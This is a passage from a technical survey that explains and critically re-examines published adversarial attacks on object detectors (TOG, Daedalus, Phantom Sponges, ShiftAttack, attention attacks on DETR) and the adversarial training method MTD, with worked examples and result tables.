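RAP also transfers to other detectors, though less strongly. The score of R-FCN, whose proposal network the attacker did not use, fell from 60.1 to 52.0 under the most effective single perturbation. Adding the perturbations from all five networks and halving the sum lowered the score to 47.0.

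Winter and colleagues point out that one-stage detectors have no region proposal network to attack. Zhang and Wang still report RAP results on one-stage detectors, including an mAP of 6.6 on SSD and 8.1 on YOLOv3. They presumably applied the two losses to those detectors' own candidates. RAP was the weakest of the four attacks they tried on SSD.

A related loss appears in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019), which describes patterns for use on real objects. It averages the following quantity over the proposals:

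$$\mathcal{L}(s_i, y^t) + s_i \, \| d_i - \Delta d_i \|_1$$

The first term measures how far a proposal's confidence is from a target such as "background". The second multiplies the confidence by the distance between the box coordinates $d_i$ and a preset false vector $\Delta d_i$. An attacker can lower this product by moving the box or by lowering the confidence, so the box term also helps to hide objects. It uses the absolute distance, whereas RAP uses the squared distance, so a distant target does not by itself produce a huge derivative.

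### Moving the final box without moving any prediction

*ShiftAttack*, which Winter and colleagues describe, displaces the detector's output by interfering with non-maximum suppression. The attacker picks boxes that were predicted for an object but overlap it poorly, and raises their confidence until they replace the better ones.

Suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide, and the detector predicts two boxes of the correct size that are too far right. The first is off by 5 pixels, with a confidence of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.90 with the true box. The second is off by 36 pixels, with a confidence of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.47. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.53 with each other, so at a suppression threshold of 0.5, the detector normally keeps the first and deletes the second. If the attacker raises the second box's confidence to 0.85, the detector keeps that one instead, and it doesn't count as a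 correct detection at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

The poor box has to be far enough from the object to count as an error but close enough to the good box to suppress it. If the good box matched the object exactly, the poor box would have the same IoU with both. With the suppression and scoring thresholds both at 0.5, any box that could suppress the good one would then also count as a correct detection. This simple form of the attack therefore depends on small errors in the clean predictions, or on a suppression threshold below the scoring threshold.

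Winter and colleagues count ShiftAttack as successful against an object if no correct detection of it remains but a false positive with the right label still overlaps it sufficiently. If the detector misses the object entirely, the attack does not count as a success.

### Are boxes harder to attack than labels?

The two scores on SSD, 0.0 and 1.5, say little about which branch is easier to attack, because the budget was large enough for either attack to destroy almost every detection. A better comparison asks how little an attacker needs for each. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, measured this for adversarial patches, small regions of an image that an attacker alters heavily while leaving the rest alone. They optimise the size, position and texture of the patches, with a separate objective for each task:

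$$L_{cls} = \sum_{b_i \in \mathcal{B}^*} w_i \, C(b_i), \qquad L_{loc} = \sum_{b_i \in \mathcal{B}^*} w_i \, R_x(b_i)$$

$\mathcal{B}^*$ contains the boxes that could detect the target object, and $w_i$ is the IoU of box $b_i$ with that object, so boxes that overlap the object more closely get more weight. $C$ is the score for the object's class, and $R_x$ is the predicted horizontal correction. Minimising the first sum hides the object from the detector, and minimising the second shifts its predicted boxes to one side.

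The classification attack succeeds if no correctly labelled box overlaps the object any more, and the localization attack succeeds if every correctly labelled box has an IoU below 0.5 with the object. Zhu and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,454 COCO images of people and 1,096 frames of driving video with cars. The table shows the average patch area, as a percentage of the object's area, at a success rate of at least 95 per cent.

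| Detector | People, hide | People, shift | Cars, hide | Cars, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.36 | 13.85 | 4.67 | 8.01 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.70 | 14.11 | 4.68 | 7.93 |
| SSD | 6.39 | 8.83 | 3.88 | 7.91 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.61 | 8.31 | 2.81 | 11.66 |

Shifting a person's box took 38 to 48 per cent more patch area than hiding the person. For cars on YOLOv3, shifting the box took about four times as much patch area as hiding the car. An attack that hides an object also meets the localization criterion, because no correctly labelled box is left to overlap the object. An attacker who only wanted to meet that criterion would therefore have needed less patch area with the classification objective.

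The box objective was at a disadvantage because it used only the horizontal correction. By the arithmetic above, a diagonal shift needs much less movement in each direction than a purely horizontal one, so an objective covering all four corrections might have needed smaller patches. The results also cover only large, unobstructed objects that every tested detector had found.

In some of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the localization attack hid the object instead of shifting its box. They applied the same horizontal objective to several older patch layouts. With two of these, Mask R-CNN no longer detected the person, so the attack changed the classification result even though its objective included no class score.

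### Damage to the other task

Zhang and Wang examined this effect on an SSD trained on clean images. They attacked it with a single PGD step at a budget of 8, once on the classification loss and once on the box-regression loss. They then measured classification accuracy and the average IoU between predicted and true boxes, using only candidates whose default boxes had an IoU above 0.5 with a true object.

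The classification attack and the box attack each lowered both the accuracy and the average IoU. Zhang and Wang call this a transfer of the attack from one task to the other, and see it as one reason why methods such as DAG work so well without a term for the boxes.

Zhang and Wang generally attribute the success of attacks on a single loss to the shared backbone and to non-maximum suppression. They took these measurements before suppression, so the backbone is the likely cause of this result. Both branches read the features it computes, so a perturbation that changes those features to mislead one branch also changes the other's input. Random damage is a less likely explanation, because Gaussian noise had little effect on Li and colleagues' detectors. A detector with a separate backbone for each task would test this directly, but Zhang and Wang's comparison covers only one standard detector.

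The drop in average IoU does not measure how many boxes became wrong. If the average fell from 0.85 to 0.70, most boxes could still pass at a threshold of 0.5. A classification attack may therefore make boxes measurably less accurate without those position errors causing much of the fall in AP50.

### Do the two gradients conflict?

Zhang and Wang also compared the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image, $g_{cls}$ and $g_{box}$. They plotted a point for each pixel value, with its entry in one gradient on the horizontal axis and its entry in the other on the vertical. The two gradients had different ranges, and the points did not follow the diagonal. Zhang and Wang concluded that the tasks are imbalanced and potentially in conflict, and took this as a reason to attack each task separately during training.

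This can be true even though each attack harms both tasks. For a small budget, a one-step classification attack changes the box-regression loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon \sum_k g_{box,k} \cdot \text{sign}(g_{cls,k})$$

where $k$ runs over the pixel values. The sum can be positive even if the two gradients disagree on most pixels. Suppose an image has three pixel values, with $g_{cls} = (3, -1, 1)$ and $g_{box} = (0.2, 0.1, -0.05)$. The gradients agree in sign only on the first. A classification attack still raises the box-regression loss by 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 per unit of budget, compared with 0.35 for a box attack. In the other direction, a box attack raises the classification loss by 1 per unit, compared with 5 for a classification attack.

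In this example, the classification gradient is large enough relative to the box-regression gradient that the gradient of the total loss, (3.2, −0.9, 0.95), has the same signs as $g_{cls}$. A total-loss attack would therefore take the same step as the classification attack, and the box-regression loss would have no effect on the step.

The scatter plot supports the claim that the gradients differ, but it is weaker evidence that they conflict. Conflict in the strict sense requires a negative cosine, so that a small step along one gradient lowers the other loss. Gradients that point in the same direction but differ in size would also miss the diagonal, since their points would lie on a steeper or flatter line. A shapeless cloud would suggest that the gradients are nearly perpendicular, so a small step along one would barely change the other loss. Two unrelated losses would also be expected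 to have nearly perpendicular gradients, since the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.002 in size for an image with 270,000 values. Attacking one task's loss also damages the other task, which suggests that the gradients do not conflict in this sense, at least for a single step.

Zhang and Wang's second picture shows the task domains, each of which is the set of images within the budget that maximise one task's loss. They attacked each loss from many random starting points around one clean image and plotted the resulting images with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep close neighbours together. The images from the two attacks overlapped in some regions of the map and were separate in others.

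The separate regions suggest that the two attacks often find different images. The distance between regions is not a reliable measure of how much those images differ, because t-SNE does not preserve large distances, and the size and spacing of its clusters depend on its settings. The map also does not show the losses, so an image in a region reached only by box attacks may still have a very high classification loss. An experimenter would have to record both losses for every attacked image, and the cosine between the two gradients at each step, over many photographs to show that the losses conflict.

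## How do attacks make objects vanish, appear or change label?

The attacks described so far raise a loss without controlling which errors result, so their effects vary from image to image. When Chow and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN by raising all its losses together, the detector reported false objects in three of their four example images and nothing in the fourth, which showed two cats. An attacker who wants a particular kind of error first decides what the wrong output should be, then chooses a loss that is low when the detector produces it.

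### One update rule and several targets

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built a family of attacks in this way. The name is short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". All the attacks on single images use the same PGD step:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x'_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L^*(x'_t, O^*))\big)$$

Here $O^*$ is a set of target detections and $L^*$ is the loss measured against it. The minus sign means the attacker goes down the gradient, changing the image to fit the wrong detections in $O^*$. The attack starts from the clean image and ends when the detector gives the desired output, or after ten steps. The budget is about 8, and each step changes a pixel value by about 2.

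For *vanishing*, the target is an empty set of detections, and the attacker lowers the detector's full training loss against it.

For *mislabeling*, the attacker keeps the boxes that the detector predicts on the clean image but replaces their labels. The full loss is then low when the detector reports the same boxes with the wrong labels. Chow and colleagues use either the *most-likely* wrong label, which is the class with the second-highest probability, or the *least-likely* label, which is the class with the lowest.

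For *fabrication*, the target is again the detector's own clean output, but with $L^* = -L$, so the attacker increases the loss measured against that output.

### Full loss or objectness loss?

In the later paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow and colleagues use only the objectness loss for vanishing and fabrication, and give both attacks an empty target. The two papers seem to describe different attacks, but for vanishing on YOLOv3 they are the same. The full loss in *TOG* is

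$$L = L_{obj} + \lambda_{noobj} L_{noobj} + \lambda_{loc} L_{loc} + L_{prob}$$

$L_{noobj}$ sums over the candidates that are not responsible for any target object. The objectness term $L_{obj}$, the box term $L_{loc}$ and the class term $L_{prob}$ sum over the candidates that are. If the target is empty, no candidate is responsible for an object, so only one term remains:

$$L = \lambda_{noobj} \sum_i -\log(1 - \hat{o}_i)$$

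This is the objectness loss for an image without objects, multiplied by a positive constant. The constant makes no difference, because the update uses only the sign of the gradient.

The two fabrication attacks differ in what they change. *Full-loss fabrication*, from *TOG*, lowers the confidence of existing detections, raises the confidence of all other candidates, and pushes labels and boxes away from their original values. It is almost the same as the later paper's random-output attack, which increases the full loss measured against the true objects. *Objectness fabrication*, from the later paper, raises the confidence of every candidate, including those on real objects, and has no term for labels or boxes.

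These formulas are for YOLOv3. On SSD, an attacker has to use the background class instead of an objectness loss and drop the limit of three negatives per positive, which would allow no negatives when the target is empty. The two vanishing attacks may therefore not be equivalent on SSD.

### A person on a bicycle

One of Chow and colleagues' test images shows a person riding a bicycle. Suppose YOLOv3 had only three candidates for this image, with invented confidences: 0.9 for one on the person, 0.8 for one on the bicycle, and 0.05 for one on an empty patch of road. The derivative of the objectness loss with respect to a candidate's raw score is the candidate's confidence minus its target, which is 1 for an object and 0 for background. The table shows which way each attack pushes the confidence and how large the derivative is when all weights in the loss are 1.

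| Attack | Person (0.9) | Bicycle (0.8) | Road (0.05) | Labels and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | down, 0.90 | down, 0.80 | down, 0.05 | no term |
| Objectness fabrication | up, 0.90 | up, 0.80 | up, 0.05 | no term |
| Full-loss fabrication | down, 0.10 | down, 0.20 | up, 0.05 | away from the clean output |
| Mislabeling | up, 0.10 | up, 0.20 | down, 0.05 | new labels, same boxes |

The vanishing loss starts at −log 0.1 − log 0.2 − log 0.95, or about 3.96, and almost all of it comes from the two real objects. If an attacker instead increases the loss for the correct answer, the derivative pushing the person's confidence down is only 0.10, because the detector is already nearly right. The plain classification attack has the same weakness on confident candidates. Targeting a wrong answer avoids this weakness, because the derivative is largest for the most confident detections and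 shrinks as they disappear.

In objectness fabrication, the road candidate starts with much less influence than the already detected person. But YOLOv3 has over 10,000 candidates in a typical image, nearly all on background. Their small derivatives add up, and each grows as the candidate's confidence rises.

Suppose a mislabeling attack aims to change the person's label to "dog", and the candidate gives "person" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.04. YOLOv3 scores each class separately, so "dog" adds −log 0.04 to the loss and "person" adds −log 0.1, for a total of about 5.5. The candidate's objectness adds only 0.1. The attack therefore mainly changes the label at first, and the objectness term becomes important only if the detection starts to disappear. On the real photograph, Chow and colleagues made an SSD report a dog on a horse when they targeted the most likely labels, and two buses when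 they targeted the least likely ones.

### What TOG does to each detector

The table gives each detector's mAP under the attacks from the later paper, in which Chow and colleagues used objectness fabrication. All the detectors were trained and tested on PASCAL VOC except the last, which used COCO.

| Detector | Clean | Random output | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most-likely label | Least-likely label |
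|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD, 300 pixels | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD, 512 pixels | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (COCO) | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

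Two of these detectors have the same clean score in both papers, which allows a rough comparison of the two versions of TOG. On the Darknet-53 YOLOv3 for PASCAL VOC, the vanishing attack left nearly the same mAP in both, as the derivation above predicts, with 0.31 in *TOG* and 0.32 in the later paper. The fabrication attack left 1.41 with the full loss and 0.25 with the objectness loss. On the larger SSD, fabrication left 8.34 with the full loss and 0.50 with the objectness loss, but the vanishing result also changed, from 9.90 in *TOG* to 6.23 in the later paper.

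An mAP close to zero does not show which error the detector made. Under fabrication, mAP can be this low even if the detector still finds every real object. If 99 false boxes for a class rank above the only correct one, precision at the correct box is 0.01, and so is the average precision. Chow and colleagues therefore also counted detections. Vanishing greatly reduced their number, fabrication greatly increased it, and mislabeling left it almost unchanged.

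Targeting the least-likely label lowered mAP more than targeting the most-likely label on every detector, but it produced the chosen label less often. With least-likely targets, the detectors mislabeled nearly all objects but gave fewer than 80 per cent of them the chosen label, whereas most of the objects mislabeled with most-likely targets received it. The least-likely label is therefore the better target for an attacker who only wants to lower mAP, while an attacker who needs a specific mistake is more likely to succeed with a class the detector already rates as likely.

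TOG is faster than DAG, but its changes to the image are more visible. A random-output attack on Faster R-CNN took 1.7 seconds per image with TOG and 8.0 seconds with DAG, which needed more than 30 steps. Chow and colleagues also measured the structural similarity between the original and attacked images, which equals 1 when the two are identical. It was 0.999 for DAG and 0.86 to 0.88 for TOG, which changes nearly every pixel.

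Chow and colleagues also trained a single *universal* perturbation that makes objects vanish from any image. Training it took 8 hours for the MobileNet YOLOv3, but adding it to a new image takes about a millisecond. It is weaker than a perturbation made for each image, leaving an mAP of 14.16 on the Darknet-53 YOLOv3 and 46.17 on the larger SSD.

Zhang and colleagues make a detector report an object of a chosen class at a chosen position, whereas TOG fabrication controls neither. They weight the detector's features by their relevance to the class and to the position, and multiply the two weights. On COCO, success rates were almost always lowest without any weighting and highest with both weights. In one example, YOLOv5 reported a fake cat only when the attack used both weights.

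### Daedalus: boxes too small to overlap

Raising the confidence of many candidate boxes may still leave few final detections, because non-maximum suppression deletes boxes that overlap too much. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by shrinking the boxes. Suppose two boxes of equal height are 100 pixels wide and their centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 0.67, so a suppression threshold of 0.5 leaves only one. If both shrink to a width of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 30/70, or 0.43, and both survive. At a width of 20 pixels they no longer overlap, so both survive at any threshold.

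For a single attacked class, the loss is an average over the candidates that the detector assigns to that class:

$$f = \mathbb{E}_i \Big[ \big(\hat{o}_i \max_c p_i(c) - 1\big)^2 + \Big(\frac{w_i h_i}{W H}\Big)^2 \Big]$$

The first term pushes each candidate's confidence towards 1, and the second pushes its area, measured as a fraction of the image area $WH$, towards zero. If several classes are attacked, the attacker averages over those too. Unlike the box-regression loss, the area term needs no true box, so this attack also has a gradient on an image with no objects.

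Wang and colleagues also tried two losses that were more direct. One penalised the IoU of every pair of boxes, and the other combined the area term with a penalty on boxes whose centres are close together. The simple loss above took the least computation time, about 22 minutes per image compared with 40 for the pairwise IoU, and had the highest success rate of the three when the attack had to reduce the loss by a large amount.

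Daedalus minimises the distortion plus a multiple of the loss, with no fixed perturbation budget, and searches for a multiple that lowers the loss by a required fraction. On YOLOv3 with COCO images, requiring the loss to fall by 10 per cent made at least 90 per cent of the final boxes false, and stronger attacks raised this to 99.9 per cent. The mAP fell from between 45 and 59 on clean images to 17.8 or less, and to zero once the required fall exceeded 20 per cent. These results come from small samples, with 10 images at each strength and 100 at two of them.

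The strong attacks worked about equally well at all the suppression thresholds that Wang and colleagues tried, from 0.5 to 0.95. In a test on one image, they also defeated soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Neither changing the threshold nor using soft-NMS helps when the boxes barely overlap.

### Phantom Sponges: more boxes, slower detection

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) uses false boxes to slow the detector down. A YOLO network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but non-maximum suppression takes longer when it receives more boxes. If it deletes none of them, it makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ boxes. Shapira and colleagues describe the worst case as factorial, but this count is quadratic. Increasing the number of boxes from 80 to 19,200 raises the number of comparisons from about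 3,000 to 184 million.

The attack is a universal perturbation $P$, which the attacker trains once and can then add to every frame of a video:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \lambda_1 \ell_{objects} + \lambda_2 \ell_{area} + \lambda_3 \ell_{IoU} \big], \qquad \lambda_3 = 1 - \lambda_1$$

The first term, $\ell_{objects}$, applies to candidates below the detector's confidence threshold of 0.25 and measures how far each one's confidence for a chosen class, in this case "car", falls short of that threshold. Suppression usually runs separately for each class, so the attack is most effective when all the false boxes belong to the same class. The second term, $\ell_{area}$, is the average area of the boxes that pass the threshold, and it keeps them from suppressing each other, as in Daedalus. The third term, $\ell_{IoU}$, favors attacks in which the detector still finds the objects it found in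 the clean image, so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer.

Shapira and colleagues trained the perturbation on 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others, using a small YOLOv5. Their budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so it is not comparable with the per-pixel budgets above.

| Setting | Boxes reaching suppression | Suppression time | Original objects still found |
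|---|---|---|---|
| clean images | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| budget 30, $\lambda_1$ = 0.6 | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| budget 70, $\lambda_1$ = 1 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

When $\lambda_1$ is 1, the third term has no weight and false boxes appear all over the image. When the third term has some weight, the perturbation puts the false boxes near the edges, because most cars and people in driving scenes are near the centre. This works less well on PASCAL VOC, where objects can be anywhere. With a budget of 30, the attack produced only 3,000 boxes on that dataset and preserved 72 per cent of the objects.

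In a video test, the stronger perturbation increased processing time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the speed from about 40 frames per second to 16. A system could limit the number of boxes that reach suppression, but Shapira and colleagues warn that this might discard real objects.

### How specific are these perturbations?

A perturbation meant to slow one detector can make objects vanish from another. When Shapira and colleagues added the stronger YOLOv5 perturbation to images for YOLOv3, only 10 boxes reached suppression. They count this as a failed transfer because the detector did not slow down. But YOLOv3 found only 10 per cent of the original objects, and YOLOv4 only 5 per cent, so the perturbation worked as a vanishing attack on both. Training one perturbation against all three versions produced the intended effect, with 11,800 to 14,500 boxes reaching suppression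 on each.

Winter and colleagues trained Phantom Sponges on a YOLOv3 with the same stronger settings and found a much milder effect on PASCAL VOC. The share of true objects that YOLOv3 found and labeled correctly fell from 85.8 to about 76 per cent, whereas Shapira and colleagues' YOLOv5 kept only 3.7 per cent of its detections on the same kind of images. Winter and colleagues attribute the milder effect to the attack's aim of preserving the original detections, but with $\lambda_1$ at 1 the loss has no term that preserves them. Another possible reason is that the perturbation was less effective on their implementation of YOLOv3.

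TOG's random-output perturbations also transfer unevenly. Faster R-CNN and the two SSD models that Chow and colleagues tested all use VGG-16 as their base network. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN lowered the smaller SSD's mAP only from 76.11 to 75.80, while those made on the larger SSD lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.37 to 35.98. Sharing a base network is therefore not enough for strong transfer, even though it mattered a great deal in Xie and colleagues' tests of DAG.

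Resizing attacked images can weaken an attack, even on the same detector. Chow and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with 600-pixel images, then resized them before testing.

| Image size | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| TOG | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
| DAG | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |

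Shrinking an attacked image restores more of the detector's accuracy than enlarging it, because shrinking removes fine detail from the perturbation. TOG's perturbations survive resizing better than DAG's, which are much smaller.

Winter and colleagues computed TOG perturbations on the YOLOv3 implementation that comes with the TOG code, then tested them on the YOLOv3 implementation in MMDetection, a widely used software library.

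| Attack | YOLOv3 from TOG, mAP | YOLOv3 from MMDetection, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| random output | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| most-likely label | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| least-likely label | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The random-output attack reduced the mAP of the detector it was made for to 1.88 but lowered the other implementation's mAP by only 16 points. The targeted attacks lowered the other implementation's mAP by 6 to 9 points. They were also much weaker on the attacked detector itself than in Chow and colleagues' tests, where the same four attacks each left the Darknet-53 YOLOv3 trained on PASCAL VOC with an mAP below 5. A fault in how the images were saved or resized seems unlikely to explain this difference, because it should also have weakened the random-output attack. The published mAP values for targeted TOG may therefore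 depend on details of the test.

Detection transformers such as DETR have fewer components for these attacks to target. They have no dense map of objectness scores and no non-maximum suppression, as *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) points out. An attacker can still make objects vanish by pushing all of DETR's predictions towards "no object". However, DETR makes a fixed number of predictions, which limits how many objects an attacker can fabricate, and shrinking the boxes doesn't help the attacker if no later step compares them.

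*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient* (AFOG) attack. AFOG learns the perturbation together with a map of weights over the image, which concentrates the changes on the most vulnerable regions. Its basic form is a random-output attack, but it also has separate modes for making objects vanish and for fabricating them.

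AFOG optimises a detection loss, but it also disrupts the detector's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the features of another. Jayasundara and colleagues attack these weights directly. They choose a wrong attention pattern for the regions with detected objects, such as equal weight on every part of the image, and run PGD until the detector's attention approaches it. With a budget of 8 and ten steps, this lowered DETR's COCO average from 42.1 to 0.97, about a quarter of the score left by the strongest earlier attack. The loss has no term for the detections, so the attacker does not choose which errors result.

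AFOG was very sensitive to resizing when Winter and colleagues tested it on DETR, which scores 80.3 mAP on their clean images. AFOG resizes each image before perturbing it. With a budget of 30, it reduced mAP to 13.23 at the new size, but only to 66.56 once they returned the images to their original dimensions. An attacker who can only supply an image file would therefore have to include the detector's resizing step when computing the perturbation. In adversarial training, the trainer can perturb the image after resizing and pass it straight to the network, so this weakness matters mainly for adversarial images that the trainer saves and reuses.

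## How does training on classification attacks, box attacks or both change a detector?

In 2019, Zhang and Wang trained the same SSD on four kinds of attacked images and compared how well the resulting detectors withstood new attacks. The first three detectors were trained on classification attacks, box attacks and total-loss attacks, respectively. The fourth was trained with their own method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), which chooses between a classification attack and a box attack for every image. MTD did best overall. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) re-tested it in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* and found no significant advantage over total-loss training when the test attack took smaller steps.

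### The two task domains

A trainer who copies adversarial training from classifiers searches the whole perturbation budget for the image with the highest total loss. Zhang and Wang narrow the search to two sets of images, the task domains:

$$S_{cls} = \arg\max_{\|\bar{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{cls}(\theta, \bar{x}, y), \qquad S_{box} = \arg\max_{\|\bar{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{box}(\theta, \bar{x}, y)$$

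The training problem is then

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\bar{x} \,\in\, S_{cls} \cup S_{box}} L(\theta, \bar{x}, y) \Big]$$

where $L$ is the total loss. An image qualifies if it is the worst one for either task, whatever it does to the other. The total loss only decides among the images that qualify, so no attack ever follows a mixture of the two gradients. Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid mixtures because they had found the gradients misaligned.

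*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) objects that an image made from only one loss may not attack both branches effectively. In the measurements on the standard SSD, however, each single-task attack also damaged the other task, which weakens this objection.

There is a more basic puzzle about the formula. Both task domains lie within the budget, so the highest total loss in their union can't exceed the highest total loss in the budget as a whole. Something similar holds for a single small step:

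$$\varepsilon \sum_k \big| g_{cls,k} + g_{box,k} \big| \;\ge\; \varepsilon \sum_k \big( g_{cls,k} + g_{box,k} \big) \cdot \text{sign}(g_{cls,k})$$

The left side is the approximate rise in total loss from a total-loss step, and the right side is the rise from a classification step. The inequality also holds with the sign of $g_{box,k}$ on the right. If the loss is close to linear over the step, a total-loss attack should therefore find images at least as bad as MTD does, by the measure both methods use. If MTD trains a better detector, there must be another reason, such as the variety of its training images or the curvature of the loss over a large step.

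### The MTD algorithm, line by line

For each image in a batch, the trainer does the following.

1. Add random noise to the clean image, within the budget.
2. From the noisy image, take one signed gradient step of the full budget on the classification loss, and project the result back into the budget. This gives the classification candidate.
3. Go back to the same noisy image and do the same with the box-regression loss. This gives the box candidate.
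4. Compute the total loss of both candidates and keep the one with the higher total.
5. Update the detector's weights to lower the average total loss over the images kept for the batch.

Suppose the budget is 8 and the noise has raised a pixel value by 3. If a higher value increases the classification loss, step 2 moves it to 11 above the original, and the projection brings it back to 8 above. If a lower value increases the box-regression loss, step 3 moves it from 3 above the original to 5 below. The two candidates are identical where the gradients have the same sign and differ by 8 to 16 elsewhere, unless a value reaches 0 or 255. With uniform noise, about half the pixel values end up at the edge of the budget.

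The published MTD algorithm chooses between the classification and box-regression losses once for the whole image. If an image contains a dog and a car, the algorithm computes one perturbation from either the classification loss of both objects or the box-regression loss of both. Li, Chen and Hu summarise MTD with a formula that takes the larger of the two losses separately for each object, which would be a different attack.

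The detector trains only on the images kept in step 4, so it never trains on a clean one. Each update takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary update, compared with about twice as much for one-step training on a single attack. A ten-step attack on each loss would need far more, so Zhang and Wang use a single step.

### How the scale of each loss affects the choice

The table gives invented losses for two images. The last column shows what would happen if the detector's designer had given the box-regression loss three times as much weight.

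| Image | Candidate | Classification loss | Box-regression loss | Total | Total with box loss × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded street | classification | 6.0 | 0.5 | **6.5** | 7.5 |
| Crowded street | box | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | **8.6** |
| Single bus | classification | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Single bus | box | 1.1 | 1.2 | **2.3** | **4.7** |

With equal weights, MTD keeps the classification candidate for the street and the box candidate for the bus. Suppose the clean street image had a classification loss of 2.0 and a box-regression loss of 0.3. In that case, the classification attack tripled the classification loss and the box attack multiplied the box-regression loss by six, but MTD still discarded the box candidate because its loss was smaller.

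If $\lambda$ is the weight of the box-regression loss, the classification candidate wins when

$$L_{cls}(\bar{x}_{cls}) - L_{cls}(\bar{x}_{box}) \;>\; \lambda \, \big[ L_{box}(\bar{x}_{box}) - L_{box}(\bar{x}_{cls}) \big]$$

For the street, this means 2.8 > 1.3λ, so the choice changes once λ exceeds about 2.15. For the bus, it changes when λ drops below 0.5. Changing the weight doesn't change the two candidates, because each attack uses only the signs of one loss's gradient. In total-loss training, by contrast, the weight affects the direction of the attack. The scale of the losses therefore still matters in MTD, but it affects which candidate is selected rather than how the candidates are made.

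On SSD, the classification loss probably has the advantage, because it also covers background candidates. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, found that the classification attack raises its own loss much more than the box attack does. They conclude that the classification branch is more vulnerable, but the two losses have different units, so the larger rise alone doesn't show that. It does suggest that MTD often keeps the classification candidate. How often depends on how much the box attack also raises the classification loss, and Zhang and Wang don't report how often each candidate was kept.

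Chen and colleagues point out that neither loss has an upper limit, so one very large term can dominate the total. In MTD, a single badly misclassified object could similarly determine which attack the trainer uses for every other object in the image.

### The 2019 comparison

Zhang and Wang used an SSD with a VGG16 backbone on 300-pixel images. They trained every version on about 16,000 PASCAL VOC images, starting from random weights rather than a backbone pretrained on image classification. The attack budget was 8 in both training and testing. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on the 4,952 test images.

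| Training images | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (standard) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| classification attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| box attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| total-loss attacks | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| classification or box attacks, chosen by MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

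All four kinds of adversarial training make the detector much more robust to attack. Every attack reduces the standard detector's mAP to nearly zero, while the adversarially trained detectors keep at least 17.2. Adversarial training also lowers mAP on clean images by 20 to 33 points.

The classification attack does more damage than the box attack to all four trained detectors, including the one that trained only on box attacks.

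Zhang and Wang conclude that MTD performs as well as or better than the best single-task detector. This holds to within 0.3 points under attack, but not on clean images, where the box-trained detector is 3.9 points ahead. MTD's advantage under attack also varies widely. It beats classification training by 7.3 points under the plain classification attack, but by only 0.5 under DAG and 1.5 under RAP, and it is 0.3 behind under the box attack. MTD's lead is clearer against an attacker who can try all four attacks and choose the most damaging. Its lowest score is 28.5, compared with 21.8 for classification training, 18.3 for total-loss training and 17.2 for box training.

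### Classification training or box training?

The paper concludes that box training keeps more clean accuracy than classification training but gives a less robust detector. The clean scores support the claim about accuracy. Two columns of the table support the claim about robustness, with the box-trained detector scoring 10.8 points lower under DAG and 5.7 lower under the box attack. But it scores 1.9 points higher under the classification attack and 0.2 higher under RAP.

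This is partly because the box-trained detector starts from a higher clean score and so can lose more. The next table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector kept.

| Training attack | Classification attack | Box attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classification | 47 | 69 | 60 | 93 |
| box | 46 | 51 | 33 | 84 |
| total loss | 47 | 70 | 68 | 105 |
| MTD | 61 | 66 | 59 | 94 |

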